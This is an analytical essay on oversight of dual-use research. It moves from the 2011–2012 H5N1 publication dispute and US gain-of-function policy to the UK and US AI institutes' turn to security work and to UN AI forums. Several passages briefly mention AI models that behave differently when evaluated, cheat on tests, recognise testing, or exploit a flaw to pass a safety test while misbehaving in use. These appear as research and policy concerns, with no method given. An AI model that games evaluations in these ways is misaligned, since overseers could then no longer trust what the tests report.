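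Both teams used ferrets, whose airways resemble human airways. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin combined a surface protein from H5N1 with genes from another flu virus, H1N1. The hybrid spread between ferrets through the air but killed none of them, according to CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. Ron Fouchier's group at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself and showed that it could become airborne without mixing with a more contagious virus.

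Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier submitted his to *Science*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the government, reviewed both. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let others make the viruses. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the Board wanted health officials to know H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, but feared the full papers would show a malicious reader how to produce one.

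Some people had good reason to see the missing details, such as health officials in countries with infected poultry, who could look for the same mutations in local samples. Sharing the details only with such people would require someone to decide who qualified, store the information securely and stop recipients from passing it on, in many countries with different laws. No system for this existed by March 2012. The Board called the need for one critical and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. Export law was one, since the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain a licence before he sent his revised paper to *Science*.

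The authors presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting in February, then revised their papers. Fouchier's new version made clear that his airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*.

The Board met again on 29 and 30 March. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The two sides disagreed about Fouchier's results as well as about policy:

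| | Twelve members | Six members |
|---|---|---|
| **Could someone soon misuse the paper?** | No, because the mutations did not seem to make a virus both highly deadly and airborne | Yes, because the airborne viruses seemed as dangerous as the original strain |
| **Would it help officials watch for a pandemic?** | Probably, by showing which mutations to look for | Not soon, because wild viruses might evolve differently and surveillance was too slow |
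| **Would secrecy harm cooperation between countries?** | Yes, if the United States seemed to be withholding useful health information | Cooperation was essential, but the paper's benefits were unlikely to arrive soon |

The members also heard a classified briefing and saw unpublished data about the virus in the wild, so outsiders couldn't fully check the evidence for the reversal. Kawaoka thought the Board now better understood the work's public health value, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

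*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods included. Fouchier's took about eight months from submission to publication, though ordinary journal review would have taken some of that time. Experts who had read the same paper and questioned its author split two to one on whether it was safe to publish, which is a good reason not to leave such decisions to one official.

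### The rules since 2012

The Board also concluded that officials should look for risks early in a project, because the work is already done by the time there is a manuscript. Most of the later rules concern gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give a germ new or stronger abilities.

| Date | What changed | Who judged the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | Policies on dual-use research with listed germs and toxins | Funders, and later research institutions too |
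| October 2014 | A pause in funding for some experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | NIH chose the projects and sent 18 letters to 14 institutions |
| 2017 | A framework that let such funding resume after review | NIH referred proposals to a group in the health department |
| May 2024 | A single policy to replace the earlier ones from May 2025 | Institutions and funders, plus the department for the riskiest work |
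| May 2025 | An executive order suspending "dangerous" gain-of-function research | Funders chose the projects |
| July 2026 | A ban on funding such research | An independent body advises funders on borderline proposals |

The 2017 framework depended on NIH to identify risky proposals among those it wanted to fund. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reports in *High Risk Research* (2026) that by July 2025 NIH had referred four projects to the department. Three went ahead after changes and the fourth got no money.

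Four may be the right number, since few laboratories do this work. But *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) points out that outsiders couldn't tell, because the department did not publish its assessments or disclose whether any researchers had withdrawn proposals after a referral. The department argued that confidentiality let reviewers criticise proposals candidly.

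President Trump issued his executive order just before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still covered research that the 2024 policy would have governed. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) that funders suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic.

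The replacement policy came on 20 July 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for experiments with any of seven outcomes, such as making a germ spread more easily or reviving an extinct one, if they could seriously harm society. A proposal that might have one of these outcomes goes to the new review body, which should advise the funder within 90 days. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

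Earlier policies relied heavily on lists of germs, whereas the new one covers any biological agent and has scientists judge the risk themselves. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought it was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warns in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy's broad definitions will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

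The 2025 suspensions remain in force until agencies have issued guidance and the review body exists. The deadline for creating the body was 18 October 2026, and the first deadline for guidance was 17 November. Both passed, apparently without an announcement of the body or the guidance. Some scientists have therefore waited about a year and a half to learn whether they can resume their work.

### Who should judge a grant

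The argument for an outside judge starts with the funder's incentives. NIH funds a project because it thinks the science is good, and then has to ask whether funding it was a mistake. It also relies on the same community of scientists to apply for grants and review each other's applications. In a law article on how NIH governs research, Bloomfield argues that science funders are especially inclined to encourage self-regulation and shield their grantees from outside oversight.

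NIH's funding of coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology is the best-known example. NIH reportedly concluded that the work fell outside both the 2014 pause and the 2017 framework. Critics think both should have covered it. Defenders reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment did not make it more transmissible. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* argues from internal emails that NIH's reviewers debated stricter scrutiny but relied on assumptions. The publisher is a campaign group with a strong view on the subject. NIH may have applied the rules correctly, but critics had little reason to trust its judgment of its own grant.

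Several proposals would take the decision away from funders. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments* supports a bill by Senators Rand Paul and Gary Peters that would create a board of eight specialists in life sciences, biosafety and national security, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. An agency could fund a high-risk project only if the board agreed. A 2024 plan from a House committee would also have let an independent body approve or reject experiments, according to Axios' *Overhaul threat* (2024).

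The review body in the 2026 policy would be weaker. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, but the funding agencies set it up and it can only advise them. NIH also still writes many of the rules for its own grantees. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a new biosafety policy to replace guidelines the agency first issued nearly fifty years ago.

Supporters of the older system doubt that a new body would do better. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that American oversight of pathogen research was imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world, and that it had taken years of work with outside experts.

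Independent experts are hard to find. Perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do gain-of-function research of concern, according to an estimate in Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024). Anyone who knows the experiments well probably does them, or has worked or competed with someone who does. A strict rule on conflicts of interest would therefore exclude many of the people best able to judge the research. The NRC had an easier start because it could take over the AEC's regulatory staff.

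Researchers may also be less open with a separate body. The 2026 policy lets intelligence and law enforcement agencies contribute to its assessments, and scientists who fail to recognise and report an unexpected danger can lose their funding. A scientist with a puzzling result might discuss it freely with a grant officer who wants the project to succeed, but consult a lawyer before telling a body with police and intelligence contacts.

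An independent board could also be too cautious. People will blame it if it approves an experiment that causes an outbreak, but they may never find out that an experiment it refused would have led to a vaccine. Experts don't agree on how much would be lost through such refusals. Four of the eight whom GAO interviewed thought gain-of-function research of concern had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and the other four disagreed.

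Arguments about who should make the final decision can miss an earlier problem, which is that a board sees only the proposals that somebody sends it. Suppose that researchers and funders recognise half of all dangerous proposals, and that the board stops 90% of the dangerous ones it sees:

Dangerous proposals stopped: 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%

Even a perfect board would stop only 50%. But suppose the ordinary board also examined a random quarter of the proposals that researchers had declared safe, before anyone funded them:

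Dangerous proposals stopped: (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) × 0.9 ≈ 56%

The 2026 policy lets the review body audit up to 25% of these declarations each year. If researchers and funders miss many risks, that power could matter more than the body's independence.

### A funder of alignment research

An institute that funds alignment research could use its grants to restrict publication without a new law. The 2026 biology policy already lets funders set conditions on how scientists share information, and one cryptographer's grant in the 1980s included a similar clause.

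Critics of the AEC worried that it would regulate too little because it was also a promoter, and splitting it was supposed to protect the public from that. An alignment institute might need a similar split to protect its researchers from too much restriction. An institute that only funded research would want its grantees' results published. If its director also had to answer to a defence ministry for leaks, holding back a borderline paper would be the safer choice, because few people would notice that it was missing. The multitask model also supports giving conflicting jobs to different people.

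The institute might have other reasons to hold back a paper. Suppose it had funded the test of whether a model behaves differently under evaluation, and had recommended that test to hospitals. A grantee then finds an easy way for a model to pass the test and still misbehave in use. Publishing the method would help dishonest developers and embarrass the institute. If the institute withheld the paper, outsiders couldn't tell which reason had mattered more. Someone with no stake in the test should therefore decide whether to publish.

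Independent judges should be easier to find for alignment research than for bird flu research, because far more than a dozen groups study alignment. But many of the best-qualified researchers work for AI companies, which have their own reasons to want a finding published or suppressed.

Limited distribution would be harder in one way than it was for H5N1, because the companies that need to know about a flaw in a safety test could also exploit it. With the bird flu papers, the Board didn't fear the health officials who needed the details. But the institute could do something virologists couldn't, which is to keep a repaired test on its own computers and score companies' models without revealing the questions. The companies would have to trust the institute with their models, though, and outside scientists couldn't check the questions for mistakes.

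Checking proposals in advance would also work less well than in biology. A plan to make a virus airborne is obviously risky, but a team studying honesty in models may find an exploitable weakness by accident. The institute would therefore have to review some results after the work was finished. It would have to do so quickly, because many alignment experiments need only a model and rented computers, whereas repeating a dangerous virus experiment takes a specialised laboratory. Other researchers might publish the same weakness before a 90-day review ended.

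Grant conditions bind only the people who take the grants. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens happens in the private sector. Its *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal funding. The 2026 policy, however, left most of this to a working group and future laws. The gap would be wider in AI, where private companies lead. If the institute's reviews were slow or unpredictable, researchers could take a company's money instead. The institute would then lose influence over their work and might never hear about their most dangerous findings.

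A narrow rule on what the institute can withhold would give researchers less reason to leave. The institute could announce in advance that it would withhold only specific things, such as working instructions for making a model evade an inspection. It could give authors written reasons for a refusal and let them appeal to outside experts. It could also publish each year how many papers it had reviewed, changed and blocked, and how many authors had withdrawn theirs.

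## What happened when AI safety institutes took on security work

Britain and the United States have both tried something like this arrangement. Each government announced a civilian AI safety institute in November 2023, connected it to defence and intelligence agencies, and dropped "safety" from its name in 2025. By December 2026, the British institute was still publishing detailed tests of the newest American models, while the American institute had largely stopped reporting on leading models.

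The two institutes mostly test commercial models for dangers that interest security agencies. Neither inspects weapons or negotiates limits on them, so their record can't show how a rival state would treat a body that did. But they are the closest existing examples of what happens to safety researchers when security agencies become their partners.

### New names and mandates

The British institute was originally meant to explore "all the risks" of AI, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's new priorities, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual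 abuse. It also rules out a focus on bias or freedom of speech.

Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected what the institute did. These statements are hard to reconcile with a promise to explore all the risks, unless the institute had never done much about bias.

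The American change came in June 2025. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, then gave the renamed centre duties that mostly concern national security. The centre got a third name in autumn 2026, when the Trump administration was promoting "super intelligence" as its preferred term for AI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties, with "SI" in place of "AI".

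| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| **Name from 2023** | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| **Name from 2025** | AI Security Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then CAISSI from autumn 2026 |
| **Earlier aim** | Explore all the risks of AI | Advance AI safety and suggest ways to reduce harm |
| **Later aim** | Study serious risks with security implications, including crime | Test for "demonstrable" security risks, assess foreign AI and help industry write voluntary standards |
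| **Main security partners** | The defence ministry's laboratory, the national cyber security centre and the Home Office | The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and the intelligence agencies |
| **Parent body** | The science and technology ministry | NIST, in the Commerce Department |

The word "demonstrable" could matter a great deal to alignment researchers. It is easy to demonstrate that a model helps a novice with a chemical weapon, but it is hard to catch a model that behaves well only under evaluation, and a strict manager could call that risk speculative. The centre's mandate does cover "covert, malicious behavior", but only in systems from adversary countries. Under a literal reading, staff would look for hidden misbehaviour in a Chinese model but not in an American one. The centre's research blog includes a post about models that cheat on tests, a problem in models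 from any country, so staff have some latitude in practice.

The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help the United States dominate international AI standards. A foreign partner might worry more about these two trade duties than about the centre's military contacts.

### Security partners before the new name

The American institute was working with the military while it still had "safety" in its name. In November 2024, under President Biden, it set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Defense Department (including its AI office and the NSA), the Energy Department (with ten of its laboratories), the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of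 Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part.

The institute chaired the task force. Members were to lend it experts and equipment and work together on tests, risk assessments and simulated attacks on models. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological dangers, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities.

The agencies shared the work fairly closely. They kept their own budgets and directors, but their staff worked on the same tests rather than only exchanging finished results. Two decades earlier, NIST had accepted an algorithm from the NSA that was probably sabotaged, so outsiders had some reason to ask who wrote each test.

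The 2025 mandate also kept the centre's own work outside the classification system by putting it in charge of "unclassified evaluations". But unclassified results are not necessarily public. None of the centre's listed duties requires it to publish anything, whereas CERN's founding treaty obliges the laboratory to make its results available.

### How the American reports stopped

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, attributes the claim to *The Wall Street Journal*, which cited several people familiar with the matter. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If the account is right, officials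 stopped publication by instruction, without having to give the justification that the classification rules would have required.

Meanwhile the administration was building a voluntary programme for testing models, and it kept much of that secret as well. The NSA took a key role. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covered the agency's plans in August, but the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were participating. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) also reports that many details were confidential. The White House finished the programme's framework in August but had not released it by September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026).

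The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The centre still publishes work. NIST is inviting comments until February 2027 on its draft advice for measuring "uplift", or how much a model helps someone beyond what they already know. It has also issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing. In October Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. The answers to its 600 questions could be used for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that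 Scale tested about 30 leading models on it. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and usually answered even when they identified a question as potentially dangerous.

The centre also published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, six days after Hsiao's article. So at least one assessment of a Chinese model appeared after the reported ban.

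Publishing only about foreign models can mislead people even if every report is accurate. Suppose the centre tests ten American models and five Chinese ones, and finds a serious weakness in four of the American models and two of the Chinese ones, which is 40% of each group. If it reports only on the Chinese models, a hospital choosing between an American and a Chinese model would conclude that the American one was safer, although the tests found no difference between the two groups.

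### What the British institute still publishes

On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. Zero Energy imitated a well-protected company's network, and its designers had not deliberately planted a way in. Both OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every run that finished, and did original security research along the way. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

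The institute also published the test's limits, so readers can judge how far the result applies to a real company. Its staff had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models more initial access than intended. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk. An institute that security officials controlled tightly might have preferred to keep such a result quiet, since criminals and foreign governments can learn from it how cheap an attack has become.

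This is good evidence that a body with "security" in its name can publish alarming findings about an ally's most advanced technology. It is weak evidence about alignment research, because a security institute would be expected to study breaking into networks. The better evidence on alignment from 2026 is the institute's case study of models working as coding assistants and the *EvalDetectBench* paper on whether models recognise when they are being tested. Both concern problems that a narrow security agenda could easily have excluded.

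A yearly count of the institute's alignment papers would depend heavily on which papers are treated as its own. *EvalDetectBench*, which has authors inside and outside the institute, could count as the institute's work or as a university's. The count could also fall because the institute had started paying outsiders for research its own staff used to do.

The institute did start funding outside research on a larger scale. In July 2025, five months after the change of name, it launched the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research. The UK government put the fund at £15 million, with grants of up to £1 million. The money and computing power came from a coalition that included Canada's AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. By February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft had joined, the fund had grown to about £27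 million, and 60 projects in eight countries had won the first grants.

These grants are probably the strongest reason to doubt that security work pushed alignment aside in Britain. The first £15 million was about twice what the American centre receives in a year. Grant holders at universities also have their own employers, who can object if the institute tries to withhold a result. But the institute still funds alignment research while advising the government on security, and several of the companies that pay for the project sell the models in which the researchers may find faults.

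Britain's AI Security Institute has continued to study subjects outside weapons and crime. It lists a large study of how chatbots persuade people, published in *Science*, and a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. It also reports that two Chinese models matched the hacking ability that leading closed models had four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

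The AI Security Institute's directors can also address the government in public. At the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on the institute's website.

### The five signs side by side

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| **How much it publishes** | Tests of American and Chinese models, alignment studies and free software | Guidance, a blog and a report on a Chinese model, but few results on leading American models since mid-2026 |
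| **How long publication waits** | No known hold on finished studies | No known end date for the halt |
| **Who can take part** | Grant holders in eight countries, companies and allied institutes | US agencies in the task force, and companies that sign agreements |
| **Data exchange with rivals** | Tests Chinese models but promises its research to allies | Tests Chinese models as "adversary" systems |
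| **Who can block a release** | Ministers, in principle | The White House, in practice |

The fourth sign was weak from the beginning. When the British government told Parliament about the new name, it promised to test models from any country but to share the research "with our allies" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Anyone in China can still download what the institute releases publicly, but that is much less than the working relationship American and Chinese weapons scientists had in the 1990s.

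Britain is least protected on the fifth sign. The institute is part of a ministry, and no charter like CERN's stops a minister from giving it the kind of instruction that the American centre reportedly received. British researchers have remained open because successive ministers have chosen to allow it.

### An international network without China

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the day after NIST announced the TRAINS task force. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the network (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and suggest ways to reduce harm.

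In December 2025 the same ten members dropped "safety" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They had met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says Britain became the network's coordinator. The new name describes the narrower task of agreeing on how to measure what models can do.

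At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network completed its first guide to good practice, meant for independent testers as well as governments. It covers how to define the purpose of a test, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper records. The guide is useful to alignment researchers because two institutes can get different scores from the same model by giving it different amounts of computing power.

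Canada's institute has separately published an article proposing that testers be as open as they can about a test's purpose and methods, and withhold only sensitive details such as weapons-related questions, hacking datasets and ways around a model's safeguards. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls this "selective disclosure". Much like the rules for magnetic fusion after 1958, it specifies what to keep secret and leaves the rest open. The network can't force its members to follow this rule, and the American halt on model reports seems to go well beyond the secrecy it allows.

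China has never belonged to the network, although the UN's newer scientific panel on AI draws on a much wider range of countries. The network had the same ten members before and after its name changed, so the change can't explain China's absence. Joint tests among allies can help the members compare methods, but they give no experience of working with a state that might want the results for its own weapons.

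### Other reasons for the loss of openness

Security ties alone don't explain why the American reports stopped. The NSA and the Pentagon had belonged to the task force for about 19 months before news of the halt, and the institute had kept publishing during that time. The work NIST lists from that period includes a second public draft of its guidelines and a joint test, with the British institute, of an unreleased model. The British institute has had closer defence ties for 22 months and still publishes.

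But the security agencies' role also changed in 2026. They had been partners in a task force chaired by a civilian institute, but by August the NSA had a leading role in a programme designed by the US government. Secrecy may depend more on whether security officials are in charge than on whether they take part.

Politics is another explanation. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. NIST's head has been running the centre as well. Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings to please the industry. In September President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" without explaining how anyone would check it.

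The publication of a report on GLM-5.2 could reflect either politics or a concern for security. A bad result for a Chinese company doesn't embarrass an American one. But GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, which anyone can download and test, so a report on it reveals little that isn't already available. A report on an unreleased American model might reveal to an enemy what American agencies will soon be able to do. The secrecy of the testing framework is harder to justify on security grounds, because an outline of which agencies test which models, and when, need not reveal a weakness in any of them.

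Lack of money is a weaker explanation for the halt. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so it could be expected to publish less. But it had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed new agreements in 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It also assessed GLM-5.2 and produced new guidance, which would have been difficult if it had been too poor to write reports. Weak finances and a vacant directorship may instead have made it harder for staff to resist the instruction.

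Some secrecy protects the tests themselves. FedScoop reports that Scale withheld DualChem's data for that reason. An institute with no security partners would have the same reason to keep some of its questions private.

Companies also keep secrets. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that measures AI abilities, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers to accelerate.

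No defence ministry had any part in Anthropic's decision to withhold the evidence. Anthropic may sincerely worry that sharing it would speed up everyone's progress and leave less time for safety work, but keeping it from competitors also helps its business. METR could still publish its main estimate, and in a separate review it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Other researchers can read that conclusion but cannot check the evidence that persuaded METR. Much of the evidence that alignment researchers want most would stay inside companies whatever governments did.

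Commercial secrecy doesn't explain the American halt well, though. Companies lend unreleased models to both institutes and could have demanded silence from both. OpenAI had also asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support, which suggests it didn't want its tests to end. The most likely cause is a White House decision, made for some mixture of security and political reasons that outsiders can't yet separate. Comparing only two institutes can't support a firmer conclusion.

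### Access, money and survival

Supporters of closer security ties argue that these ties keep a safety institute alive and useful. The American institute was in trouble in early 2025. The new administration disliked AI regulation and had left the institute out of an international summit in Paris. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that officials planned to rename the institute but keep its duties largely the same. The final name dropped the word "safety", but the institute survived. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents its survival as a sign that its core mission had support in both parties. An institute that worked mainly on bias would probably have had less support.

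Security work may also persuade companies to give institutes access to their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in 2026 to give the American centre models before release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can look for dangerous abilities. Alignment researchers could learn a lot from such models, because safeguards can hide how a model would behave without them. But under current arrangements, outsiders may never see what the centre finds.

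In September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. The institute has no legal power to demand models, so it depends on the goodwill of companies and, evidently, of the White House. Its close ties to British security agencies didn't prevent the interruption, and may have made it more likely if American officials saw early access as a security asset to share on their own terms.

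The argument that work with defence agencies attracts large budgets is the least convincing, because the American centre does such work and doesn't have a large budget. Some people in Washington hope that its move towards the White House will bring more funding, but by November the move had brought only closer supervision. The British institute's larger budget may owe as much to the government's general enthusiasm for it as to its security work.

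Critics say security ties narrow what an institute studies. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw the partnership with the defence laboratory as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. It warned that putting advanced models into systems for those uses carries serious risks, including the models' vulnerability to cyberattack. A safety institute that helps the armed forces adopt AI might become reluctant to advise against it.

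The agenda narrowed in both countries. Britain dropped bias, and the American mandate no longer mentions safety as an aim. The government also chose the subject of DualChem, after Scale asked which national security topic to start with. Britain has kept alignment research so far, perhaps because ministers regard a model that people can't control as a security risk. That view gives alignment a place in a security institute that research on unfair hiring software doesn't have, but the place depends on how officials define security.

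Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the British institute should now rely less on early access to models. They suggest it could act as an honest broker on technical questions, because Britain is neither of the two AI superpowers. They also suggest it consider a large research programme on verification. That would bring it closer to military AI control, where a broker would need the trust of both China and the United States. The institute would struggle to win both countries' trust while promising its research to allies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also advise it not to stretch its staff by becoming a research funder, although it already funds research through the Alignment Project.

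## Civilian and military AI in current diplomacy

A diplomatic process would have to commission a verification research programme that both China and the United States trusted. Governments are now trying two kinds of process. At the United Nations, they discuss civilian and military AI in separate forums. The American and Chinese presidents deal with both at the same meetings, but have left much of the work to trade officials.

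### Separate forums at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 and limited both to the non-military domain (resolution 79/325). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who review existing research and write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments and others discuss that report and compare their rules.

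Governments discuss military AI in at least three forums. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, discusses it in general. A group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Outside the UN, the Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM).

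| Forum | Mandate | Recent steps | Who objected or stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assess research on the opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI | The General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 | The United States and Paraguay voted against |
| Global Dialogue | Discuss civilian AI governance and share good practice | The resolution set meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 | The United States had rejected global governance of AI in 2025 |
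| First Committee | Military AI and peace, with a focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" | A second resolution arranged informal discussions in Geneva for 2026 | Russia and North Korea voted against the first resolution, in 2024 |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Draft elements of an agreement by consensus, "without prejudging its nature" | The group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026 | The United States and Russia opposed a 2025 General Assembly resolution backing the talks |
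| REAIM summits | Agree voluntary principles for military AI | 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 summit in Spain endorsed its declaration | China and the United States did not endorse it |

The separation seems to have suited China, which voted for the scientific panel and could take part in civilian work without accepting the REAIM principles.

Excluding military AI from the panel's scope did not win over the United States. The American delegate objected that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. Excluding weapons can protect a forum from disputes about them, but the American objection was about who should govern AI and would have applied even if military AI did not exist.

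The panel's membership rules have helped more. Members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality. Two Americans therefore sit on the panel with two Chinese scientists, even though the American government voted against it. The systems analysis institute near Vienna similarly survived the loss of American government support because its members were scientific academies.

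The panel only reviews existing research. Its members can compare published evidence on whether models behave differently under evaluation, but they have no mandate to run such tests together or exchange unpublished data. The panel gives rival scientists regular contact without the joint technical work that Ding thought complex safety technology required.

The panel's reports are public, so delegates to the autonomous weapons talks can read them. Information passes much less easily from the military side to the panel. If an army found that a targeting model could detect when it was being tested, neither the army nor the delegates would have any duty to tell the panel. The UN arrangement is therefore a one-way version of the option in which separate bodies exchange only results.

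### What military carve-outs leave uncovered

A military carve-out is a clause that excludes military or national security uses from a law or an institution's mandate. The best-known example is Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The article excludes AI systems to the extent that they are marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a ministry or a private company.

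The exemption depends on the word "exclusively". A company that sells the same image-recognition system to hospitals and armies has to meet the Act's requirements, because the system also has a civilian purpose. A version made only for an army is exempt. If the police later start using that version, it comes under the Act, and whoever puts it to the new use has to make sure it complies.

EU lawmakers had a legal reason for the exemption, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. The Council of Europe's convention on AI similarly excludes national defence entirely and doesn't require its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

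A military carve-out helps civilian researchers because a regulator that never receives military files has less need for security clearances and less to hide from foreign colleagues. However, it causes problems when a civilian model becomes part of a weapon.

Suppose a company tests a general-purpose model and finds that it misbehaves in 2% of cases when it doesn't recognise that it's being tested. A contractor then trains the model further on military records, and the rate rises to 12%. The civilian regulator may have the 2% figure, but nobody has to report the 12% figure to it. An alignment researcher who studies why further training makes models worse would want the 12% figure most.

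Some law still applies to the adapted model. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to decide whether a new weapon would be illegal under international law. But each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results. The United States has not ratified the protocol, although it conducts reviews under its own policy. Carve-outs therefore leave military models subject to some rules but almost no outside testing.

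An institution could narrow this gap without taking charge of weapons. For example, it could ask governments to report the general kinds of failure they find in military versions of civilian models, but no details of the weapons themselves. It would still depend on governments to volunteer the reports.

### The American and Chinese talks

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. Officials had met once in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks gave valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

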